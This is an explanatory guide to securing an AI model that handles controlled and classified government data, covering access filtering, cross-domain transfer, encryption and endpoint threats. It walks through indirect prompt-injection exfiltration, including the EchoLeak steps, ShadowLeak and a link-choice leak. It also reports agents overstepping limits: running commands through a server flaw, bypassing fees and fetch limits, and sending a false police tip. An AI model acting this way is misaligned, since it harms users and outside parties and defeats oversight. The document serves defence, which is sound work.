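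Controlled information in a request may leave the region where the agency stores its data. With one of Microsoft's government options, stored data stays in the region the agency has chosen, but the service can process a request in either Arizona or Virginia, depending on which has better availability. The agency's data-flow diagram should show both locations.

To save computing time, inference servers often keep the intermediate numbers computed from the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. These numbers are derived from the prompt's text, so a shared server should keep each customer's separate. Caching complete answers is riskier. If the application saves Dana's answer and reuses it for similar questions, a colleague with no role in the case could ask what is happening with Lee and receive that answer. The application would not run a search, so it would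 not check the colleague's permissions. It could limit reuse to people who are allowed to read every passage the answer was based on. For CUI, it may be simpler not to cache answers at all.

The draft letter is CUI. The summary "Lee faces a two-week suspension" is also CUI because it reveals the same protected fact, even though it repeats no sentence from the memo. A count of last year's suspensions across the agency might not be CUI, unless the number is small enough to identify someone. Software cannot reliably judge whether an answer is CUI. A cautious default is to give the answer the label of any CUI passage in the prompt and let the specialist remove the label if the final text contains nothing protected. This default will label some answers unnecessarily. For example, an answer about leave rules would be labelled CUI if the search also returned Lee's memo.

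Some vendors also keep copies of prompts and answers so that software or staff can look for misuse, which puts CUI on the vendor's systems, where its reviewers can read it. In mid-2025, Microsoft had enabled only part of its abuse monitoring for Azure OpenAI in its government cloud, and no feature of the service there stored customer data at rest. Automated content filtering was still on by default. Agencies therefore had one less copy to track, but Microsoft made customers responsible for detecting misuse, so an agency might have to keep its own copy. Microsoft also left open the possibility of enabling features that store data later, so agencies should check again periodically.

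### Whose permissions the search uses

Dana may read Lee's memo, but most of her colleagues may not. The search can enforce this if the index stores an access list with each passage and the application passes along the identity of the person asking. For a user u and a set of passages D, the search ranks only

A(u) = {d in D : u may read d}

and puts the best few matches in the prompt. The filter has to come before the ranking. If the search picks the five best passages from the whole index and then removes the forbidden ones, a user with narrow permissions may get nothing, even though the sixth and seventh passages were both useful and permitted.

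A developer can easily build an assistant without this filter. The indexing program needs to read everything, so the developer gives it a service account that can, and the application uses the same account to answer questions. Every search then runs with the service account's permissions, so A(u) is the whole index for every user. When a clerk asks about recent suspensions, Lee's memo goes into the prompt. The only barrier left is a standing instruction to the model not to reveal other people's records. The model may follow that instruction most of the time, but the clerk can keep rephrasing the question to try to get around it.

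Even a good filter depends on accurate access lists. If the index copies the lists once a night, someone who leaves the case in the morning can still search the memo until the next copy. Checking permissions in the original document store at query time avoids the delay but makes searches slower. The lists may also grant too much access. A folder accidentally opened to a whole department does little harm while nobody knows it exists, but a search by meaning will find it. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches an organization's email and files. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) cites a November 2024 report that customers had found the assistant could let them read HR documents and chief executives' emails.

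The researchers, who work at Microsoft, argue that a system should also check the permissions of everyone who will see the answer. For a group of participants P, the search would then rank only

A(P) = {d in D : everyone in P may read d}.

When Dana writes to Lee, P contains both of them. Dana may read every disciplinary file, but Lee may read only the one about Lee, so the assistant could use that file but not a similar case about somebody else. This would keep another employee's name out of the letter. If Dana reviews drafts before they go out, the system could ask for her consent to use a passage that Lee may not read. If the assistant sends letters without her review, it would have to leave the passage out.

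The rule is restrictive when the agency writes to outsiders. Lee's lawyer has no access to the agency's document store, so the assistant would have little material to use unless Dana kept approving exceptions. People who approve exceptions all day tend to stop reading them. The rule still seems worth the trouble for a personnel office, because so many of its letters go to people who may see only their own records.

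### Instructions hidden in documents

Permission checks control which text enters the prompt, but not how that text affects the model. A language model receives Dana's request and the retrieved passages as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. An attacker can exploit this by planting an instruction in material that the assistant will read later, such as an email or a job application. This is called indirect prompt injection, and the model may carry out the planted instruction using Dana's permissions.

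Bhatt and colleagues give an example of a leak that gets past human review. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides instructions in the message to look up a project's revenue and propose a date that matches it. Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply. The assistant finds that the revenue is $7 million and suggests May 7. Alice sees an ordinary date and sends the email. She was allowed to read the figure and to write to Bob, so an AC-4 rule that checked only those two permissions would have let the data through.

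Microsoft 365 Copilot had a weakness of this type. Researchers at the company Aim Security found it in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak; its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack worked:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded like a normal request to a colleague so that Microsoft's injection filter misses them.
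2. The employee later asks Copilot about an internal matter, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files.
3. Following the planted instructions, Copilot puts sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer, using a link format that its output filter does not catch.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically and so sends out the address, with the details in it.

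Microsoft allowed images only from approved domains, which should have stopped the last step. But one approved domain belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, and it passed the data to the attacker. The employee did not have to click anything, whereas an earlier Copilot flaw required the victim to click a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) dates that earlier flaw to February 2024 and reports that Microsoft fixed it that July.

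Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and reported no known attacks on customers. On the standard ten-point severity scale, Microsoft scored it 9.3 (critical), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Reddy and Gujral match the steps to SP 800-53 controls. Mixing an outsider's email into a question about internal files is a failure of AC-6 (least privilege), and the outgoing links and images involve AC-4 and SC-7. Copilot might still have passed an assessment of these controls, since it had an input filter, a link filter and a list of approved domains. An assessor would have had to test whether the approved domains could relay data elsewhere.

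A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email could make the research agent collect private data from the inbox, add it to an attacker's web address and visit that address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the customer's own monitoring might have missed the request because it came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there was no evidence of a public campaign against victims. An agency's own firewall likewise cannot control what a vendor's agent does from the vendor's data centre.

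### What attack tests measured in 2026

The best public measurements come from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The models worked as agents, using software that let them take actions such as changing files or operating a website. Participants wrote text for a place an attacker might control, such as an email or a code comment, and tried to make the agent do something harmful. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to hide what it had done. In one, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

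Attackers succeeded against every model, 8,648 times in all. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of the models was SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained specifically to resist prompt injections. Some strategies worked across several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so an attacker might be able to use the same attack against agencies that use models from different vendors.

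Half a percent sounds low, but an attacker can send many emails. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker needs 8 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 139 at 0.5%. The better model therefore gives defenders more chances to notice the attack, but 139 emails is not many for a determined attacker.

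Real attempts are not independent. The contest was also easier than most real attacks because participants could see the conversation so far, knew which action they had to trigger and got immediate feedback. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test longer attacks that adapt to the agent's responses. They also turned off extended reasoning in most of the models, so the same models might behave differently in normal use.

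Newer models have since replaced many of those tested. Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. In November, Gray Swan was running a three-week bounty contest against the agent software that companies use in real products. That contest should be more informative for buyers than a test of the model alone.

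An agency should be careful with a vendor's claim that automated attacks never succeeded. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) explains why two recent methods fail against leading models. Each trains an attacking model by rewarding it for successful injections, but against a strong target the attacker never succeeds, so it gets no reward and learns nothing. A success rate of zero may show only that the attacker was too weak. OpenAI has reported better results with GPT-Red, an internal attacking model. An agency can ask the vendor who or what carried out the attacks and how many attempts they had.

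### Designs that separate instructions from data

One common defence is to label outside text by its source and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. Reddy and Gujral recommend this, and it is easy to add. But it depends on the model following that instruction, so it lowers the success rate of attacks without guaranteeing that they fail.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, prevents the model that reads the documents from deciding which actions to take. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another model extracts information from the untrusted documents but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the plan and checks each action against a policy. If Dana asks for a summary of Lee's file, the plan has no step for sending email, and nothing in the file can add one. The separation makes the assistant somewhat less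 capable. In its designers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

Bhatt and colleagues object that their meeting-date attack would still work. Alice did ask for a reply to Bob, so the plan already includes searching her files and writing to him. The hidden text changes only what the assistant looks up and which date it proposes. They add that an attacker can get around CaMeL's policies by disguising the data, as with the $7 million. This is a good objection to a policy that inspects the reply's wording, but it seems weaker against one that tracks which documents went into the reply, because a date derived from a restricted file would carry the restriction whatever it looked like. Blocking the reply on those grounds would come close to Bhatt and colleagues' own rule that every participant must be allowed to read every source.

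Permission rules protect confidentiality but not the integrity of the agency's actions. The agent that marked the deadline email as read could cause harm without revealing anything to an outsider. An assistant therefore needs limits on what it can do as well as on what it can read. For example, an agency could require a person to approve each change to a record.

Displaying an answer can also send data out of the application, as EchoLeak showed. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon fixed a similar problem in its Q for Business assistant by not rendering links. The personnel assistant could go further and show answers as plain text, with no outside images, and its users would lose very little.

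### Agents with outbound access

An agent can cause trouble outside the boundary even when nobody has attacked it. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published examples from its own testing and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four types:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
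- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using URL-shortening services to get past limits in the tool that fetches web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and described the real-world impact as minimal. Claude queried a state agency's database without paying its fee and sent an invented tip to the Philadelphia police, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). The disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026).

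Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools would reliably catch such behaviour. The tools blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. Rijo points out that Anthropic didn't disclose in the report how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed, so nobody can use the report to estimate how often an agency's agent would do the same.

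The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. An office assistant that drafts letters should behave much better than a model told to break into a network, but an agency that left the assistant connected to the internet would still be relying on its good behaviour.

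SP 800-53 already has a suitable rule in an enhancement to SC-7, which requires a system to deny network traffic by default and allow it only by exception. For the personnel assistant, the list of exceptions could be very short.

| Destination | Outbound rule |
|---|---|
| Inference endpoint | Allow requests from the application's own account |
| Personnel database | Allow reads with the user's permissions; block changes |
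| Public pay and leave regulations | A separate program copies them in each night; the assistant never visits the website |
| Everything else | Block the connection and alert an administrator |

Agents that do research on the web need a longer list of approved domains, and the incidents suggest several ways such a list can fail. A URL shortener hides the real destination, so the network should check every address in a chain of redirects, not just the one the agent requested. The Teams service in EchoLeak posed a similar problem because its domain was on the approved list but it would fetch pages from domains that weren't. Approving a website also should not approve everything an agent can do there. An agency might let an agent read a police department's pages but require a person to approve any form it submits. That rule would have caught the false tip, though perhaps not the unpaid database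 query, which may have been hard to distinguish from ordinary reading in the network traffic.

Restricting an agent to a list of exact addresses may not stop it from leaking data. Willison (2026) describes a rule in Claude's chat product that let its fetch tool open only addresses that the user had typed or that had come from its search tool. This stopped an attacker from having the model build a new address containing private data. But Ayush Paul found that the tool could also follow links embedded in web pages. A hostile page can offer many links, and the model can reveal information by which one it opens. With 1,024 links on a page, each choice conveys 10 bits, so three choices could convey a nine-digit Social Security number. An agent that handles CUI should therefore not be able to browse pages an outsider controls, even if it can only read them.

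If the agency enforces these rules inside the fetch tool, they cover only that tool, while a network rule also covers any other program the agent can run. If the agent runs on a vendor's servers, the agency has to get the same restriction through the vendor's settings or the agreement that CA-3 requires, and then test it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to use unexpected internet access before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. This is a useful second layer, but a classifier can miss things. In the same review, Anthropic found that models had used various misconfigurations in its supposedly closed test environments, without compromising any system outside them. An agency could easily make similar mistakes, so it should regularly try to reach a forbidden address from inside the agent's environment,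 especially after an update.

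## Classified networks and transfers between levels

The personnel assistant's short list of allowed destinations would still allow too many for classified files. Suppose the agency also employs people undercover and keeps their records on a Secret network, which has no ordinary connection to the internet or to the office's everyday machines. Marcus, a specialist who works on that network, wants the same assistant Dana has. The agency can bring the model onto the network fairly easily, but almost nothing the model produces there may leave without review.

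### Labels and the two rules

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the standard model of this arrangement in the 1970s, turning Defense Department policy into rules a computer could enforce. Every file has a label. A running program has one too, which can't exceed the clearance of the person using it. The model then imposes two rules:

- No reading up: a program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's label.
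- No writing down: a program may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's label.

The ban on writing down is aimed at Marcus's software rather than at Marcus, whom the government has already cleared and trusts to keep secrets. A program running with his permissions could copy a Secret record into an unclassified file without his knowledge. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot similarly sent out data that its user was allowed to read.

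A label has two parts, a level L and a set of compartments C. The label (L₁, C₁) dominates (L₂, C₂) when

L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ contains every compartment in C₂.

Classification levels are ranked from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret, but full labels also include compartments and cannot always be ranked. For example, if ORCHID and GRANITE are two invented compartments, someone cleared only for Top Secret ORCHID is not allowed to read a Secret GRANITE report, despite having the higher level. Neither label dominates the other, because each includes a compartment the other lacks.

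If a model summarizes two reports, the summary needs a label that protects both. The join of two labels is the lowest label that dominates both of them:

join = (the higher of L₁ and L₂, all compartments in C₁ or C₂).

For a Secret ORCHID report and a Top Secret GRANITE report, the join is (Top Secret, {ORCHID, GRANITE}). Adding a third compartment would also protect both reports, but it would exclude readers unnecessarily. Even the join can be too strict, since a paragraph of the summary may draw on only one report. A person can then give that paragraph a lower marking, as the rules for US classified documents already allow.

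The join accumulates over a conversation. Once the assistant has retrieved an ORCHID file, the text stays in the model's input, so a later answer about leave rules has to carry the ORCHID label too. Marcus can clear the label by starting a new conversation. This is harder if the assistant keeps a memory of past conversations, because that memory drifts towards the highest label it has ever held. Some designs from the late 1960s had the same problem with shared files. A dictionary opened while someone was writing a Secret report became Secret too.

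### What may move up and what may come down

Data passes between networks of different classification through a cross-domain solution, an approved device or service that inspects the data. For transfers up to a more classified network, the solution can include a one-way link with a light transmitter on the lower side and only a receiver on the upper side, so no signal can physically return. For transfers down to a less classified network, it usually accepts only a few simple formats, checks every field and may hold the file for a human reviewer.

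| Item | Direction | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| New weights and software patches | Up | Check that they are genuine, scan them and import them |
| Public regulations and unclassified records | Up | Copy them in on a schedule |
| Search queries to an unclassified service | Down | Block them and search a local copy instead |
| Answers and draft letters | Down | A person reviews each one |
| Logs and error reports | Down | Remove free text, then review what remains |
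| Weights retrained on Secret files | Down | Keep them on the Secret network |

When the assistant runs a live web search for Marcus, it sends his words to the lower network. A query that pairs an employee's real name with a foreign city could expose that employee. This risk is easy to overlook because Marcus may read public web pages, so a search looks like harmless reading down. The safe way to read down is to copy the public material up to the higher network first.

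Error reports can also leak prompts. When an inference server crashes, its software may save the contents of memory to help engineers find the fault, and that memory could include the prompt. A report containing only an error code and a time is much easier to release.

Reviewers can't rely on a list of forbidden words to check the model's answers, because it would catch the name "ORCHID" but miss a paraphrase that avoids it. Reviewing retrained weights for Secret facts is nearly impossible, so the weights stay at the classification level of their training data.

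A stricter standard, called noninterference, helps explain why. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer described it in 1982. A system meets it if users at the low level see the same outputs whatever happens at the high level. For low inputs l and any two sets of high inputs h and h′,

low output(l, h) = low output(l, h′).

If the agency trained a model on Secret files and gave it to Dana, changing those files could change her answers, so the model would fail the standard. A server shared between levels can fail less obviously if Dana's answers slow down whenever the Secret users are busy, because she can learn something about their activity by timing the answers. Few practical systems meet the standard perfectly, but it helps find leaks that a check of file permissions would miss.

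The Bell-LaPadula rules protect only confidentiality. They would let anyone send a poisoned model up to the Secret network, because no secret information flows down. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model protects integrity by reversing the rules, so that trusted programs don't read untrusted data and untrusted programs can't write to trusted files. Under Biba's rules, a trusted program couldn't read a model from the internet until somebody had vetted it. An agency needs both kinds of protection, and much of the work of importing a model is vetting it.

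### Bringing in a new version

A cloud company does most of this work in its own classified region, while an agency with its own servers does it all. The details vary, but an import might go like this:

1. On an unclassified machine, staff download the weights, the inference software and the settings. They check the developer's digital signature and record a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
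2. They scan the software and reject weight formats that can run hidden code when a program opens them. Safer formats hold only numbers and descriptions of their layout.
3. They test the model on unclassified questions, including attempts to make it misbehave, and an assessor reviews the evidence.
4. An authorized person approves the transfer. The files cross through the cross-domain solution or on approved media.
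5. On the Secret network, staff recompute the hashes and compare them with the originals.
6. They test the model again using real Secret material, which they could not take to the unclassified machine.
7. If the authorizing official's conditions are met, they switch users over and keep the old version in case the new one fails.

Testing and approvals take far longer than copying the files. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each is 140 gigabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second. If the new version includes a different embedding model, staff must also rebuild the whole retrieval index, because vectors from different embedding models are not comparable.

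The hashes show that the files arrived unchanged, but not that they were safe to begin with. Inspection at the crossing can't show that either, since a filter is no better than a vulnerability scan at detecting sabotaged weights. The tests before and after the transfer therefore matter more than the checks at the crossing.

Delays are common even without a classified crossing. GenAI.mil is the Defense Department's platform for AI tools on unclassified work. On June 16, 2026, Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be available there in early July. It arrived roughly eight weeks late, on August 31, after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. An isolated network would also have required the transfer and a second round of tests.

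Users may also lose features. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's complaint that work taking 20 minutes with a commercial assistant at home took four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's lack of an API and the inability to build agents or connect the tool to an inbox. This is one anonymous person's estimate about an unclassified platform, and the department was already training sailors to build agents that July. But missing connections are likely to be a bigger problem on an isolated network, where each connection needs approval.

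The agency also loses much of the vendor's help. If the assistant starts producing garbled letters, Marcus can't send the vendor an example. Unless the vendor has engineers with clearances who can work on the network, staff have to describe the fault in unclassified terms or make up a harmless prompt that triggers it. The vendor's monitoring doesn't reach the network either. When the vendor spots a new attack in its commercial traffic, it can patch its hosted service the same day, but the isolated copy stays vulnerable until the next import. Some delay is tolerable because outsiders have fewer ways to reach that copy, but an agency should still have a faster route for urgent fixes than for new features.

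### Services authorized at Secret and above

On April 16, 2025, Microsoft announced that its Azure OpenAI Service could handle work at every US government classification level. Phillips (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*, gives the dates:

| Environment | When the service gained approval |
|---|---|
| FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 | September 2024 |
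| Top Secret cloud | Early 2025 |
| IL6 (Secret) | Early February 2025 |

The Defense Information Systems Agency approved the service at IL6 about five months after IL4 and IL5. The Top Secret approval follows a separate intelligence community directive, ICD 503. Microsoft also offered its search service and a catalogue of open-source models in the classified clouds. These are useful for an assistant like Marcus's, which needs its document index and embedding model on the same side of the boundary as the language model. Google announced in April 2025 that its isolated cloud, which can run Gemini, was authorized for Secret and Top Secret work.

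By September 2026, the department was using several developers' models on classified systems and had nearly finished replacing Anthropic's. Military users of Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for supporting intelligence and operations, could use newer OpenAI models and xAI's Grok. Emil Michael, the department's research and engineering chief, told Vincent and other reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with its developer, because any model can fall behind.

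His argument is stronger for isolated networks than for ordinary ones. An office on the internet can switch vendors fairly quickly, but Marcus's office would have to wait for another import. Keeping a second model ready avoids the wait but requires more hardware and another set of tests for every update. Michael also reported that users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Anthropic's model and found Grok faster than both, though he was defending a decision his department had already made.

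### Unclassified facts that combine into a secret

Labels can fail to protect secrets even when every program follows them. Suppose Dana's unclassified system holds a table of leave dates for overseas staff, with the names removed, and newsletters from an embassy that mention which diplomats are away. Neither source identifies an undercover employee, but matching dates could reveal one if Dana asks the assistant to compare the two.

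Executive Order 13526 allows classification by compilation, in which a collection of unclassified items is classified because together they reveal an additional association or relationship. That association or relationship must meet the order's standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

A model's answer may be Secret even when the join of its sources' labels is Unclassified. Software that combines the labels of a model's sources therefore gives only the lowest label the answer could need. Whether the answer needs a higher one depends on its meaning.

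People have always been able to make such connections, but a model with a search index makes them quickly and for anyone who asks. A collection of 10,000 documents contains about 50 million pairs, before counting groups of three or more, and no official could review them all in advance. Classification guides, which list what is classified in a programme and at what level, can name the combinations that are predictable.

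If Dana's assistant produces a Secret answer, the agency has an information spill on an unclassified system. The answer may already be in the saved conversation, a cache and the logs. The simplest precaution is to remove one of the data sources needed to produce such an answer. Dana probably doesn't need the overseas leave table, and removing it is cheaper than moving her whole office to a Secret network.

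### Who marks the output

In government work, the person who writes a document from classified sources also marks it. In this process, called derivative classification, the writer carries the sources' markings forward or follows a classification guide, and puts a name or personal identifier on the result. Marcus should do the same when he keeps a draft from his AI assistant, because a person has to be responsible for the markings, even if the software can suggest them.

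If the answer reveals something no source or guide covers, an official with delegated power to classify information for the first time, called an original classification authority, has to decide whether to classify it. An employee without that power who thinks something new needs classification must protect it and send it to an agency that can classify it, which then has 30 days to decide. Dana should treat her matched list as classified while she waits, and report it without pasting it into an ordinary email.

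The Defense Department wants AI to do more of this work. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools from the Air Force. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a small deployment was to begin within six months. By late November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) was describing a rollout.

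In his memo, Feinberg blames current procedures for wrong classifications and for trapping useful data in separate systems. According to an Air Force notice from August, hundreds of officials can make original classification decisions, often with outdated programs, and the department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

If the pilot succeeds, the memo would make ACME "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. That phrase could describe a database of officials' decisions, which would help Marcus find the right guide and apply it consistently. It could also describe software that makes the decisions, although Executive Order 13526 gives that authority to officials. The Pentagon did not immediately tell Lawrence which models the pilot would use.

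Josh Wallin, a defense researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce human mislabelling and that most information probably isn't sensitive enough for an error to matter much. He also warned that mistakes could happen faster, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from separately declassified facts. His first two points are fair for much of the backlog, but a 1% error rate across 140 million pages would still mislabel 1.4 million. The pilot should count pages labelled too low separately from pages labelled too high, because a combined error rate would hide the errors that expose secrets. It should also test combinations of documents, since a tool that labels one page at a time could label every page correctly and still miss a secret that several pages reveal together.

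### One system for several levels

Keeping a separate assistant on each network costs money and splits up information that belongs together. The Air Force is working on multi-level security, in which one system holds information at different classifications and shows each user only what their clearance allows. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Air Force's AI strategy gives priority to automating this so that forces in the field can get the information they need.

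Collins reports that Ron Wilcom of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions favours one search index, strictly filtered by each user's attributes. Wilcom argues that separate stores lose context and are harder to run. He would keep the model and its prompts inside the secure environment. The filter works like the permission check on Lee's memo, and the search considers a passage only if the user's label dominates the passage's label.

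In *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications*, Özgür and Uygun (2024) propose filtering the search and also training separate parts of the model, called experts, for each combination of job role and classification level. A router would use only the experts a user may access. Their example has four roles and five levels, which makes 20 experts. Adding compartments would increase the number quickly. Four levels and five compartments allow 4 × 2⁵ = 128 labels, before counting roles. Özgür and Uygun ran no experiments, so their claim that the design prevents leaks is untested.

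The main argument against a shared system is that a search bug could put a Top Secret passage in an unclassified prompt if the filter fails. With separate networks, a bug in Dana's search can't return Marcus's files because her network doesn't hold them. On a shared system, the agency would need to scrutinize the index, the router and the inference server's memory as closely as it does a cross-domain solution. That effort may be worthwhile for a headquarters whose analysts constantly combine sources, but it isn't for a personnel office with a few Secret files.

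### Replacing the encryption

An isolated network still has to connect buildings, sometimes over lines that an adversary can tap, so the traffic between them is encrypted. In December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets encryption requirements for national security systems, called for some of that encryption to be replaced faster.

The change was already under way because future quantum computers could break today's main public-key methods, which let two machines agree on a secret key or check a digital signature. On October 1, NSA (2026) restated that new commercial products for national security systems must be able to support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and that older equipment that can't should be phased out by 2030. An executive order in June had also moved the wider federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

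On December 2, NSA (2026) told owners and vendors of national security systems to accelerate immediately, citing a second reason for urgency, discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms. NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

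According to the joint statement, the weaknesses reported to the government are unrelated to the papers Anthropic released that week on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An early report, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), had linked the warning to those papers. The lattice results offer no practical way to break the standards, but Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. Agencies should therefore move to the new algorithms and, as NSA recommends, buy equipment that can change algorithms again.

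For Marcus's assistant, the most urgent problem is traffic. An adversary can record encrypted prompts and answers now and decrypt them once a method becomes available, and NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca compares three periods: x, how long the information must stay secret; y, how long the replacement will take; and z, how long until someone can break the old encryption. The agency has a problem if

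x + y > z.

If a cover identity must stay secret for 25 years and the agency takes four years to switch to new encryption, the last traffic sent under the old encryption must remain secure until 29 years from now. New encryption can't protect traffic an adversary has already recorded, so each month of delay adds to the traffic an adversary could later decrypt.

Stored weights are better protected. Agencies commonly encrypt files with AES-256, which NSA's new suite of algorithms, CNSA 2.0, retains. The key may be the weak point if the system protects it with an older public-key method. Someone who copied the encrypted weights and the protected key could decrypt the weights later. By then an ordinary base model might be obsolete, but a model trained on undercover records could still reveal names. The agency should also treat a transfer of weights between two sites as traffic, since an adversary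 could record it.

Signatures create a different danger, which NSA calls "trust now, exploit later". Staff check the developer's signature when they import a model. If an attacker learned to forge that signature, altered weights would pass the check, and the hashes would show only that the altered files had arrived intact. Server firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine, has the same weakness, and NSA warns that the firmware's signature checks may be impossible to update after purchase. An agency buying servers for a classified model in 2027 should require quantum-resistant firmware signatures.

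"Immediately" can only mean starting now, because NSA's steps will take months or years. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) points out this timeline and notes that some steps must happen in order. For example, an agency can't issue new certificates before it has set up the authorities that sign them. Supply is also limited, as only 16 post-quantum products held the required federal certification as of September. An office running a classified model could begin by listing every link that carries its prompts or weights, then replace the encryption first on the links that leave the building.

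## The inference endpoint

Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the model, but the inference endpoint decrypts the prompt and answers it. An attacker who can send requests to the endpoint can query the model as any employee would, without intercepting traffic. If nothing limits the number of requests, they can do this thousands of times a day. They can also look for a flaw in the software that handles the requests.

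Suppose Dana's office now runs the assistant on the agency's own servers, using an open-weight model and an adapter trained on several thousand of the office's past letters. Dana's application sends requests to the endpoint, but any other program that can reach the address can send requests too, unless the agency prevents it.

### What an attacker can gain

The DoD guide lists 23 threats to an AI system in use, without ranking them. It relies heavily on ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the non-profit MITRE. The threats are easier to work with when sorted by what the attacker gets.

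| Gain | Threats on DoD's list |
|---|---|
| The model | Extracting it; replicating it; training a proxy for it; full access to it; theft of intellectual property; discovering its family; discovering its ontology (the range of outputs it can give) |
| Its data | Taking data out through the inference interface; inverting the model to reconstruct data; inferring whether a record was in the training data |
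| Its service | Denial of service; cost harvesting; chaff (junk) data; evasion; injection; eroding the model's integrity; continued training after deployment |
| Its host | Broken authentication or access control; misconfiguration; physical access |
| Only a way in, or a rehearsal | Access to the inference interface; access through a product built on the model; verifying an attack |

These categories overlap, since an injected instruction can also be used to steal data, as in EchoLeak. The amount of training data an attacker could recover by querying the model depends mainly on what the office trained it on.

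DoD gives one broad mitigation for all 23 threats, which is to secure the operating environment with configuration control, identification, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. It then lists many controls without matching them to threats, so the team has to do that. In its guidance on AC-23, the control for data mining protection, NIST suggests limiting the number and frequency of queries. DoD includes AC-23 in its list for developing models but not in its list for deployed ones, where bulk querying is a bigger danger. Teams may add it, and an office with a sensitive adapter probably should.

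### Working out weights from scores

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The last step of that computation is a multiplication:

z = W h

The hidden vector h is a list of d numbers that the earlier layers compute from the prompt, where d is the model's width. W is a fixed table of weights with d columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by h gives z, the list of scores.

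The vocabulary is much larger than the width, so the scores are less varied than they look. In a toy model with five tokens and a width of two, every list of five scores is a mixture of the same two columns of W. After seeing two unrelated lists, an attacker could make any later list by adding multiples of those two. In general, if Q is a table of score lists from many prompts and H holds the matching hidden vectors, then

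Q = W H, so rank(Q) ≤ d.

The rank is the number of linearly independent lists, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. An attacker can send random prompts until new lists stop raising the rank, which then equals the model's width.

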